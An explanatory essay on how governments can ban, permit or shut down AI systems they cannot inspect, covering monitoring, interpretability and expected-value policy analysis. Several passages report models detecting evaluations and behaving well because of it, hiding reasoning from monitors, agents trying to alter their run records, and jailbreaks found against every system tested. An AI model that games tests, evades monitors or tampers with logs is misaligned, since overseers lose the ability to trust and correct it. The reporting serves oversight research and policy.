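# Banning, permitting or shutting down AI systems that governments cannot inspect

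## Why precise rules need inspection, and what can be inspected now

Governments control most dangerous products by setting conditions the products must meet. A car may be sold if it protects its passengers in a crash at a set speed, and a drug may be sold if trials show that it works and does little harm. This approach suits artificial intelligence (AI) poorly because of how modern AI models are made. Developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function, on huge amounts of data instead of writing the model's behaviour line by line. Training sets the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. The problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people use them for the widest range of tasks.

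A government that cannot inspect an AI system well enough to set precise conditions for it has only blunt options. It can ban the system, allow it, or keep the power to stop it in an emergency. The US government took a blunt measure in June 2026, when it issued an order against two models from the AI company Anthropic.

Inspection means examining a system's internals, test results, visible reasoning or records closely enough to say what it will do in cases not yet seen. A fine-grained condition is a rule that allows a system only if it has, or lacks, a specified property that someone can check. One example is "A developer may release this model only if it refuses to help design a pathogen." This rule is easy to write but hard to check, because it covers every request anyone will ever make and an inspector sees only a sample of them.

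### Crash tests and benchmark scores

Car regulators also have to predict future cases from a small sample of tests, and physics lets them do so. US rules require crash tests at a few set speeds, mostly 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). By Newton's second law, F = m × a, the force on a car (F) is its mass (m) times its acceleration (a). A slower crash decelerates the same car more gently and so puts less force on it, which means regulators don't need to repeat the test at lower speeds such as 20, 30 and 40 km/h.

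*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the pattern for all regulation that rests on science. It argues that a test supports conclusions about untested cases only if a causal theory connects the two, and that testers need the same theory to choose which cases to test. Drug trials also follow this pattern. If the right dose depends on body weight, researchers can recruit patients across a range of weights and apply the results to later patients. The theory need not be perfect. Drugs have side effects that nobody can explain, and regulators use the best theory available at the time. The paper maintains that science has no such theory for neural networks.

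A network does have a formula:

O = φ( … φ( φ( x · W₁ ) · W₂ ) … · Wₖ )

Here x is the input turned into numbers, each W is a table of weights, and φ is a simple fixed function that determines how strongly each unit in a layer fires. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies φ and passes the result on, until the network produces the output O, such as the next word of a sentence. An engineer knows what the mass in Newton's law stands for and can weigh the car. But a network has billions of weights, training set them to values that improved its predictions, and none has a predefined meaning. So we can use the formula to calculate the output for any given input, but it gives us no shortcut for finding the outputs for all other inputs.

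The usual substitute for a theory is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that produces a score. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who uses one to check a talking toy for children. The regulator writes three dangerous requests and three harmless ones, and the toy refuses only the dangerous ones. But the word "help" happens to appear in all the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones. A network that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would answer a request for bomb-making instructions that left the word out. A larger benchmark makes such a crude accident less likely, but the regulator still cannot tell which accidental patterns remain. Some real networks have learned similarly odd patterns, such as a tendency to answer yes to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a", whatever came next.

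Disclosure does not cure this. A regulator who receives the training data, the network's design and the test protocols, as transparency laws such as the European Union's AI Act envisage, still has no theory of what the weights will do. Mathematical proof has not filled the gap either. Checking even that a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter, for every possible input, is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. (That is a statement about the worst case, and it leaves room for proofs about particular networks that engineers have built to make proof easy.)

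Sampling can support a rule about a model's error rate in familiar use, even if nobody understands how the model works. Statisticians draw sound conclusions from random samples without a theory of the mechanism, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A developer who samples a million ordinary conversations can estimate fairly well how often the model will err in ordinary conversations next week. The estimate becomes unreliable when new cases differ from the sample, as the cases that worry governments usually do. For example, an attacker may look for an input that the testers missed, or a customer may connect the model to a tool that did not exist when they tested it. Sampling therefore cannot support a rule that a model will never do a certain thing.

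### What tests of behaviour can establish

A behavioural test gives a model a task and records what the model does. A model that completes the task has the ability, but one that fails may still have it if the testers prompted it badly or gave up too soon.

The same asymmetry holds for safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science department, looks for inputs that get past these safeguards, known as bypasses or jailbreaks. It had found some form of bypass for every system it tested, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But the time its testers needed to find a universal bypass, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several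 hours between one generation of models and the next. A rule that no bypass may exist would have kept all those systems off the market. An official can check a rule that a skilled team must need at least five hours to find one, though what a pass means depends on how skilled the team is.

Car testers have the further advantage that a steel frame bends in the laboratory as it does on the road. AI models increasingly pick up signs that they are being tested. In one evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0%, which means the testers recorded no conduct at odds with what its developer intended. The company's own researchers distrusted the figure. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of recent interpretability work, recounts that the model had recognised the evaluation and behaved well because of it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel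 Nanda of Google DeepMind named the case as one of those that had shaped his thinking about the field. The problem had grown by late 2026. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, the possibility of an evaluation came up in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A good score on such a test is evidence of how the model behaves when it is tested, but a regulator also wants to know how it behaves the rest of the time.

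### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is the closest thing an inspector has to a statement of the model's reasons. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the method misses some cases and that the opportunity to use it might prove fragile. A written plan to do harm is strong evidence of such intent, and a monitor may find it before the harm occurs. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the model is safe, since a network can do part of its work without writing anything down.

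AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Some weakened faster than the institute's researchers had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One test asked models to solve mathematics problems with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they rarely keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this kind of behaviour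 happens in ordinary use. Monitors that see only a model's actions, not its reasoning, also missed more.

Developers report the same trend in their own models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found their newest models harder to monitor than earlier ones, and Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

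For someone drafting a rule, the trend may matter more than the current level. If a 2025 law had allowed only models whose written reasoning a monitor could follow, it would guarantee less with each new generation of models, even if its wording stayed the same.

### The inside of the network

An inspector who has a network's weights can measure every number that passes through it as it runs (its activations). The field of interpretability tries to use those measurements to explain what the network is doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible, until Chris Olah and others began a systematic attempt to do it.

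By late 2026, researchers had tools that could find particular things inside a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines single neurons, the small units that make up a network, in open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. They also identified harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The most important result for a regulator concerns "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. If a licence required a developer to remove such knowledge, a test of the model's answers could therefore indicate compliance even when an inspection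 of its internals showed that the knowledge was still there.

Two leading interpretability teams have stopped treating a full account of a network's mechanisms as their main task, although such an account would do for networks what Newton's law does for cars. Anthropic's team long aimed at that full understanding, but Lindsey, a member of the team, describes a substantial shift over the past year towards work that could help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explained. Lindsey argues that developers soon need tools that read activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less and investigators have real incidents to explain. He does not present the shift as a defeat.

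### Logs and documents

Officials are most familiar with inspecting records. Logs, test reports, lists of training data and the minutes of a release decision show what a system did and whether its developer followed its own procedures. Courts and accident investigators ask for these records, but the records are a poor guide to cases that have not arisen yet.

Training data is a partial exception. In a 2025 experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and later compared eight techniques for uncovering it. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that analysis of the training data was among the most effective, but that the planted goal was probably easier to trace than one arising from many diffuse influences. Logs also need protection from the systems they record. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves,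 had tried to alter their own run records. The agents' reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, however, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a wider AISI study, drew on interviews with 25 experts from companies, government, NGOs and universities. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode without effective intervention. It recommends new techniques to fall back on, among other remedies. Researchers disagree about whether any technique could one day make a network legible enough for precise rules.

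### The dispute over legibility

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately), another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks the field misread its own examples. For years, most researchers believed that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run short of space, so a researcher must untangle a network before studying it. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

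The claim calls for caution because Goodfire has an interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. But Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, an inspector would still have to work out what billions of connections among them will do with an input that nobody has tried. According to a course outline by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several layers of defence.

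Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compares neural networks to markets and the products of evolution, which develop by keeping whatever works and may have no explanation that a human would find rational. He expects engineers to make models fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but never perfectly so, and he suspects that networks become less interpretable as they become more powerful. He thinks laws that demand perfect explanations will hold up poorly over time.

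Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives part of this intuition a mathematical form. Treat the model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. Measure the complexity K of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. For a reader who can cope with explanations up to complexity k, the smallest achievable error is

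ε(k) = the minimum of error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k,

and Rao shows that ε(k) is greater than zero whenever k is less than K(f). The proof takes a few lines. If an explanation simpler than the model agreed with it on every input, the explanation would compute the same function, and the model's own shortest program would then be shorter than its shortest program, which is absurd. Any explanation that really simplifies must therefore be wrong somewhere. From this and related results Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can have unrestricted capabilities, explanations that humans can follow and negligible error all at once.

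The theorem limits less than its wording suggests. It does not establish how large the unavoidable error is or whether it falls on inputs that anyone cares about. Nor can anyone work out the limit for a given model, because there is no general method for computing K. Rao also finds that an explanation confined to one region of inputs can be far simpler and still accurate there. This matters for law because a fine-grained condition concerns one property over some range of cases, not the whole model. Precise conditions look attainable for a model that reads X-rays from one type of machine, since the range is narrow. A frontier model takes any text from anyone, so the range is nearly everything, and the limits that Rao and Stanovsky et al. describe apply most strongly.

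### Four reasons why a system escapes inspection

An official who hears that a model is a black box should ask why, because the word covers four situations with different remedies.

Sometimes nobody, including the developer, can answer the question because the science is missing. A larger budget for the regulator or a legal right of entry won't change that soon. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

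In other cases the answer exists, or someone could find it, but the regulator has no access. In the planted-goal experiment of 2025, one team of auditors could only send requests to the model as an ordinary customer would, and it failed to discover the hidden goals. Legislation can provide access, for example by placing evaluators inside companies.

A system may also be located abroad or exist in copies nobody has counted. A regulator cannot compel a foreign developer to open its records, and anyone who downloads published weights can retrain them into a model no inspector has seen. Publishing weights does help research, as Shone and Dunlap's use of open-weight models shows. But an inspector can study the original and still learn little about an altered copy that someone else is running.

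An official who receives a credible warning may have to act before any laboratory can report. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed in October that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear earlier, during development.

The reason a government cannot inspect a system should shape its response, especially how long any restriction lasts. If inspectors lacked time, a stop can end when they finish the examination. If they lacked access, it can end when the developer grants it. If the science needed for inspection does not yet exist, there is no obvious end date, and an order that lasts "until the developer shows that the model is safe" is a ban of unknown length, whatever it is called. If the system is abroad or copies of it are scattered, an order may not reach it at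 all.

### The coarse options

A coarse intervention is a government measure that treats a whole system or class of systems alike because the government cannot tell safe cases from dangerous ones. A prohibition is a standing legal ban on building, selling or using a class of systems. An emergency shutdown power is legal authority to order someone to slow, suspend or withdraw a running system. Unconditional permission allows a system without any approval, test or duty specific to AI, while general law, such as the law on fraud or negligence, still applies. Such permission is as coarse as a ban because it also treats dangerous and safe cases alike.

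Governments can write precise rules about how an AI system is used without seeing inside the model. A rule can set a minimum age for users, keep the system out of air traffic control, or require a doctor's signature before a recommendation reaches a patient. An inspector can verify each of these by looking at people and places. Stanovsky and colleagues similarly propose requiring human approval wherever a network takes part in a high-risk decision and, for low-risk uses, a clear statement to users of how the system can fail. Such rules reduce the damage a bad output can do, but they don't make the output more predictable. They also depend on someone controlling access to the system, and nobody controls access when a person runs a published model on a private computer.

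## Weighing a ban, permission and a shutdown power

Officials who cannot write precise conditions can still compare the coarse options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Three numbers are enough for a first comparison, though all three are hard to estimate for a frontier model.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a developer wants to release a system that is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can tell which. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, B the benefit to society if it is safe, and H the loss if it is dangerous. A ban yields zero, since society gets neither the benefit nor the loss. Unconditional permission yields

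(1 − p) × B − p × H

Permission beats a ban when this value is above zero, which means that p must be below the break-even risk

p* = B / (B + H)

In an invented example, permitting an AI system brings a benefit of $10 billion if it is safe and a loss of $300 billion if it is not. The break-even risk is 10/310, or about 3.2%. If officials put the risk at 5%, permitting the system would lose an average of $5.5 billion (9.5 − 15 = −5.5), so they should ban it even though it is 95% likely to be safe.

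The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of H to B. The argument that AI will transform the world, and that both numbers are therefore enormous, is not by itself a reason for or against a ban.

Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the loss, because the rest falls on other people or exceeds what the company owns. Its break-even risk is then 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, compared with 3.2% for society. At any risk between those two figures, the company gains on average by releasing the system, while society loses.

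### How good a test must be

Now let the government test the system and permit it only if it passes. The test catches a share d of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects a share f of safe ones, so the policy is worth

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × B − p × (1 − d) × H

With a catch rate of 80%, a false rejection rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, this comes to 8.55 − 3 = +5.55. A fairly crude test turns an average loss of $5.5 billion into a gain of about the same size, because only about 1.2% of the systems that pass are dangerous, well below the break-even risk.

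The gain shrinks as the catch rate falls, and it vanishes at about 43%. Below that rate, even a system that passes is more than 3.2% likely to be dangerous, so the official should ban it whatever the result. If the risk before testing is only 2% and the test catches fewer than about 16% of dangerous systems, the official should permit even systems that fail. In both cases the test result doesn't change the decision, and the official is left to choose between a blanket ban and blanket permission.

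The official also has to know the catch rate, which can look higher than it is if a model behaves well because it detects a test. An official who believes the rate is 80% when it is actually 30% expects a gain of $5.55 billion but gets an average loss of $1.95 billion.

### How much a shutdown power must avert

A government that cannot test well may permit the system and keep the power to stop it. If a stop averts a share s of the loss, permission is worth

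(1 − p) × B − p × (1 − s) × H

At a risk of 5%, the expected net benefit of permitting the systems with a shutdown power is 9.5 − 15 × (1 − s), where s is the share of the loss that the power averts. This is positive if the power averts more than about 37% of the loss. But officials will sometimes stop safe systems. If these false alarms destroy a fifth of the benefit, 9.5 falls to 7.6 and the power must avert more than about 49% of the loss.

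The share of the loss that a shutdown power must avert rises steeply with the danger. Without any false alarms, it must avert 70% of the loss at a risk of 10%, and 87% at 20%. If the risk stays at 5% but the possible loss is $3 trillion, it must avert 94%. The share it can avert depends on how much of the harm is still to come when the order takes effect, and a shutdown may come late or miss some copies. Shutting down a system that commits fraud every day prevents further fraud, but shutting down one that has already given someone the design of a pathogen prevents much less of the harm.

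The table compares the options in billions of dollars, using the test described above. The shutdown power averts half the loss, and false alarms cost a fifth of the benefit.

| Risk (p) | Ban | Plain permission | Permission after a passed test | Permission with a shutdown power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +6.90 | +8.31 | +6.42 |
| 5% | 0 | −5.50 | +5.55 | +0.10 |
| 10% | 0 | −21.00 | +2.10 | −7.80 |
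| 20% | 0 | −52.00 | −4.80 | −23.60 |

At a risk of 1%, this shutdown power does slightly more harm than good, because false alarms cost more than the losses it prevents. It can also do more harm than good when a government already uses a good test. At a risk of 5%, the test leaves only $3 billion of expected loss, while false alarms would cost $1.71 billion, so the power would have to avert at least 57% of the remaining loss to be worth using.

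### When nobody knows the risk

Informed people disagree widely about p, which the calculations so far treat as known. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study in which experts and forecasters estimated extreme risks from AI. The estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100.

Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, and the official trusts them equally. The average is 5.05%, so the expected value of permission is about the same as if both had agreed on 5%. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% estimate. An official who follows the average will ban the system, even though one of the two advisers thinks permission is worth $9.7 billion.

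Another approach is to minimise regret, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. If the optimist is right, a ban forgoes $9.7 billion. If the pessimist is right, plain permission costs $21 billion. Permission with the shutdown power from the table has a worst regret of $7.8 billion, so it is the best choice under this rule. A more cautious official, who looks only at the worst average result, would still choose the ban, whose average result is never below zero. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the regret rule to how much computing power a developer should commit to safety research, comparing the possible commitments across 13 assumptions about how the technology might behave.

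### Waiting to learn

An official can also wait. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth, to 9, but lets the official learn for certain whether the system is dangerous. The official then permits it only if it is safe, so at a risk of 5% waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Even at 2%, where the risk is low enough to justify permission, waiting is worth 8.82 and permission now is worth 3.8. Permission now is better only if the risk is below about 0.33%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

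Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, the estimate falls over time according to

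dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Their example starts with a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. With this formula, the estimate drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. They also assume that half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy lets industries adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

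If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster, even though it offers more, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison.

The case for waiting depends on what society learns in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society discovers the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology, and they leave other assumptions about learning to future work. Joshua Gans (2025) examines one such alternative in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He finds that if people learn about harms only by using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, so that problems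 appear sooner and society can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of his work, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

Gans's objection changes the sum above, because if the official learns nothing from a year's delay, the risk is still 2% a year later and about $1 billion has been lost. But the official could allow faster adoption without allowing a full release. Suppose the developer may serve only a tenth of its customers for a year, the trial reveals whether the system is dangerous, and a dangerous system does only a tenth of the damage. At a risk of 5%, the trial is worth about 8.55 − 1.5 = +7.05. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies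 deciding whether to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and of a trial with limited losses, but not of deploying at once, because a company that waits or runs a trial can go ahead after good news and withdraw after bad.

A trial is a poor way to learn about harms that don't shrink when fewer people use the system. If one customer can cause the whole $300 billion loss, the same trial is worth −6.45, which is worse than plain permission. Gans's argument therefore suits harms that build up in public view, such as damage to schooling. For a single catastrophic misuse, the official needs a way to learn without releasing the system.

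### Capping scale

A government that cannot see what a system will do can often measure its size or number of users. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper explains how to use such a measure when the regulator cannot know what the developer has learned about the danger. The greatest hazard is what they call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator who knew the same facts would stop. In the calculation above, this happens when the risk is between 3.2% and 25%.

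Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for each further step. If it stops there because of bad news, the regulator would also have wanted it to stop. At the limit, the developer must stop however confident it is, because the regulator cannot tell well-founded confidence from weak optimism. They prove that no other scheme of taxes and limits has a better worst-case result across the ways the developer's learning might unfold. In several of their examples, the possible loss is unbounded without a hard limit. The regulator may move the limit, but only in response to what it has learned itself.

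*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, covers the case where people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. It shows that a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period then gives the best guarantee. Of the policies that give this guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever had happened in the meantime. In hindsight, the economists judge the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

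These results support a coarse rule between a ban and permission, but they don't determine where an official should set the cap, which still depends on p, B and H. A cap on size also works only if size predicts danger fairly well.

### Rivals who do not stop

A ban yields zero only if it prevents the loss. Suppose a foreign developer would release a similar system anyway and cause a share r of the same loss. The ban then yields −p × r × H, and the break-even risk rises to

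p* = B / (B + (1 − r) × H)

If rivals would cause half the loss anyway, the break-even risk is 6.25%. At a risk of 5%, permission is now the less harmful choice, losing $5.5 billion compared with $7.5 billion for the ban. This is the usual argument against stopping alone, and it depends on r being fixed. But a rival may be racing because the first country is, and the rival's officials can use the same formula to justify permitting the systems themselves.

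Calls for AI regulation often conflate rules on use with rules on development, which Koonin (2026) separates in *Regulating AI Development*. He considers domestic rules on AI use broadly feasible and notes that governments are already making them. Traditional regulation works less well on the development of ever more capable systems, because that development happens at a global frontier.

Rivals also limit how long a government can wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than 12 months. A rival would need about that long to catch up. In the paper's scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would carry a monthly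 risk about 57 times the ceiling. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research.

Both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. If it is productive enough, the developer can do safety research first and then catch up using its growing supply of computing power. Under one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and are not predictions. They still show why an official should ask, before ordering a pause, how much safer the system will be when the pause ends.

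### Making developers reveal the risk

The developer may know more about p than the government does. Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, sees this as the basic difficulty, since a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and the company knows it. A vague rule has also had the effect of a ban on useful systems. Fryer reports working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because the legal exposure wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms chose more on merit than human judgment alone did.

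Fryer proposes letting companies choose between two sets of rules. A company can open itself fully to a certified auditor and face lighter duties in return. Or it can keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it was not careless. An audit does little harm to a safe company but is ruinous for one with something to hide, so a company's choice reveals which kind it is.

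In the calculation above, liability works well if the company can pay. A developer who knows that its system has a 1% risk expects to pay $3 billion in damages and gain $9.9 billion, so it releases the system. At a 9% risk, it expects to pay $27 billion and gain $9.1 billion, so it doesn't. The government gets the right decision in both cases without knowing p. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans likewise finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance.

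But if the company can pay only $30 billion before it goes bankrupt, the riskier developer expects to pay $2.7 billion and releases the system after all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which analyses a race to build AI as capable as people, considers the extreme case, an extinction that leaves nobody alive to pay. It proposes that the developer deposit a large sum before release and get it back only once the system has proved safe. The deposit and any later damages would have to total $300 billion to give a developer the same break-even risk as society, and few companies could raise that much.

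The audit option has a different weakness, because it can punish a company for hiding something only if the auditor can find it. A developer may also be sincerely wrong about its own system, in which case its choice shows the developer's confidence rather than the system's risk.

### Precaution and permission

Much of the public argument over AI regulation is about p, H and who has to prove what. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe a "hard" form of the precautionary principle, which prohibits an activity that might endanger the public unless those who want to pursue it prove that it is safe. They reject it because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. For example, they think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. An official who uses the formula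 should include in B any deaths that the AI system would prevent.

A milder form, which the European Union endorses, weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate, which amounts to the expected-value sum. Some scholars defend a strict rule only for catastrophes such as extinction, where they treat the loss as infinite. As H grows without limit, B/(B + H) falls toward zero, so even a tiny risk justifies a ban. But the formula gives no answer if B is also infinite, and Winter and Bullock reply that it might be, since a powerful system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

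For the permissionless side, Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants governments to enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, wants regulators to act only against demonstrated market failures, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. Both either treat p as low until someone shows otherwise or expect courts and markets to limit H. Winter and Bullock object that nobody would apply this approach to private ownership of nuclear weapons, and that AI may come to matter as much in war as those weapons do.

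The burden of proof matters most when inspection is weak. If nobody can prove a system safe or dangerous, requiring the developer to prove safety amounts to a ban, and requiring the government to prove danger amounts to permission. An official who accepts either rule has in effect chosen an option without estimating p.

Both camps also appeal to option value, with each wanting to postpone the step it considers harder to undo. Advocates of precaution want to delay the technology until people understand it, while the International Center for Law & Economics argues for delaying regulation. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which favours delaying the technology. But Winter and Bullock observe that regulations also tend to persist, and the Center recommends that AI rules expire on a set date unless renewed.

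### Testing radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending heavily on the ability to regulate later. They would require developers to report on their most capable systems. They would also protect whistleblowers, fund government testing, hire experts and improve security at AI companies. They argue that these steps would place only a negligible burden on developers. For example, a US reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

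In the calculation above, such spending pays off mainly by raising the catch rate. At a risk of 5%, improving a test from 43% to 80% is worth $5.55 billion for a single system. That is a strong argument for funding inspectors, but it doesn't justify their recommendation to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money". They argue that even if a measure is 95% likely to be wasted, the 5% chance that it works would justify its cost a thousand times over. A 5% chance of the improved test is worth about $280 million, so their claim holds here only for measures that cost less than about $280,000. However, they have in mind a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, and if B and H are a thousand times larger, the limit rises to about $280 million.

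Their argument also assumes that a failed measure wastes only the money spent on it. But a clumsy testing regime that rejects one more safe system in every hundred would lose $95 million in benefits at the original stakes. More funding also cannot produce a better test if the necessary science does not exist.

Developers keep releasing systems while the government prepares. Allowing this is the right policy if the present risk is below the break-even level, but a harmful one if the risk is already 5%. Winter and Bullock rely here on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That may be a reasonable starting point for technology in general, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular frontier model carries a risk of 2% or 5%.

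They deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. The omission is a serious drawback when inspection is poor. If the risk is 5% and the test catches fewer than 43% of dangerous systems, a shutdown power may be the only thing that makes permission better than a ban. If it averts 80% of the loss, it remains worthwhile until false alarms and misuse destroy about 68% of the benefit. That percentage excludes damage to political freedom, which an official has to weigh separately.

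## Writing a prohibition

Officials can ban AI systems without saying which ones are safe, but the drafter of the ban must still specify which systems it covers. The wording must be clear enough for a company to obey and a court to apply. The drafter also has to decide what the law bans, whom it binds, what counts as proof, how heavy the penalty is and who is exempt.

A law can ban a use of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour; a capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen; or an input, such as more than a set amount of computing power for training. An order can also name specific products, as the US order of June 2026 did with two of Anthropic's models. The choice mainly affects how a violation can be proved. Witnesses and documents can show how someone used a system, and a data centre's records can show how much computing power went into it, but someone has to examine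 the system itself to show what it can do.

### The European list of banned uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act mostly bans particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions. An inspector can prove most of these breaches without understanding how the AI system works. If an employer runs emotion-recognition software on video of its staff, an inspector can prove the breach from the contract, the cameras and the server logs, whether or not the software's guesses are right.

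The list applies to the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them. Employers may still use AI to infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may still use live facial recognition in public places to look for missing people or for suspects in certain serious crimes. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

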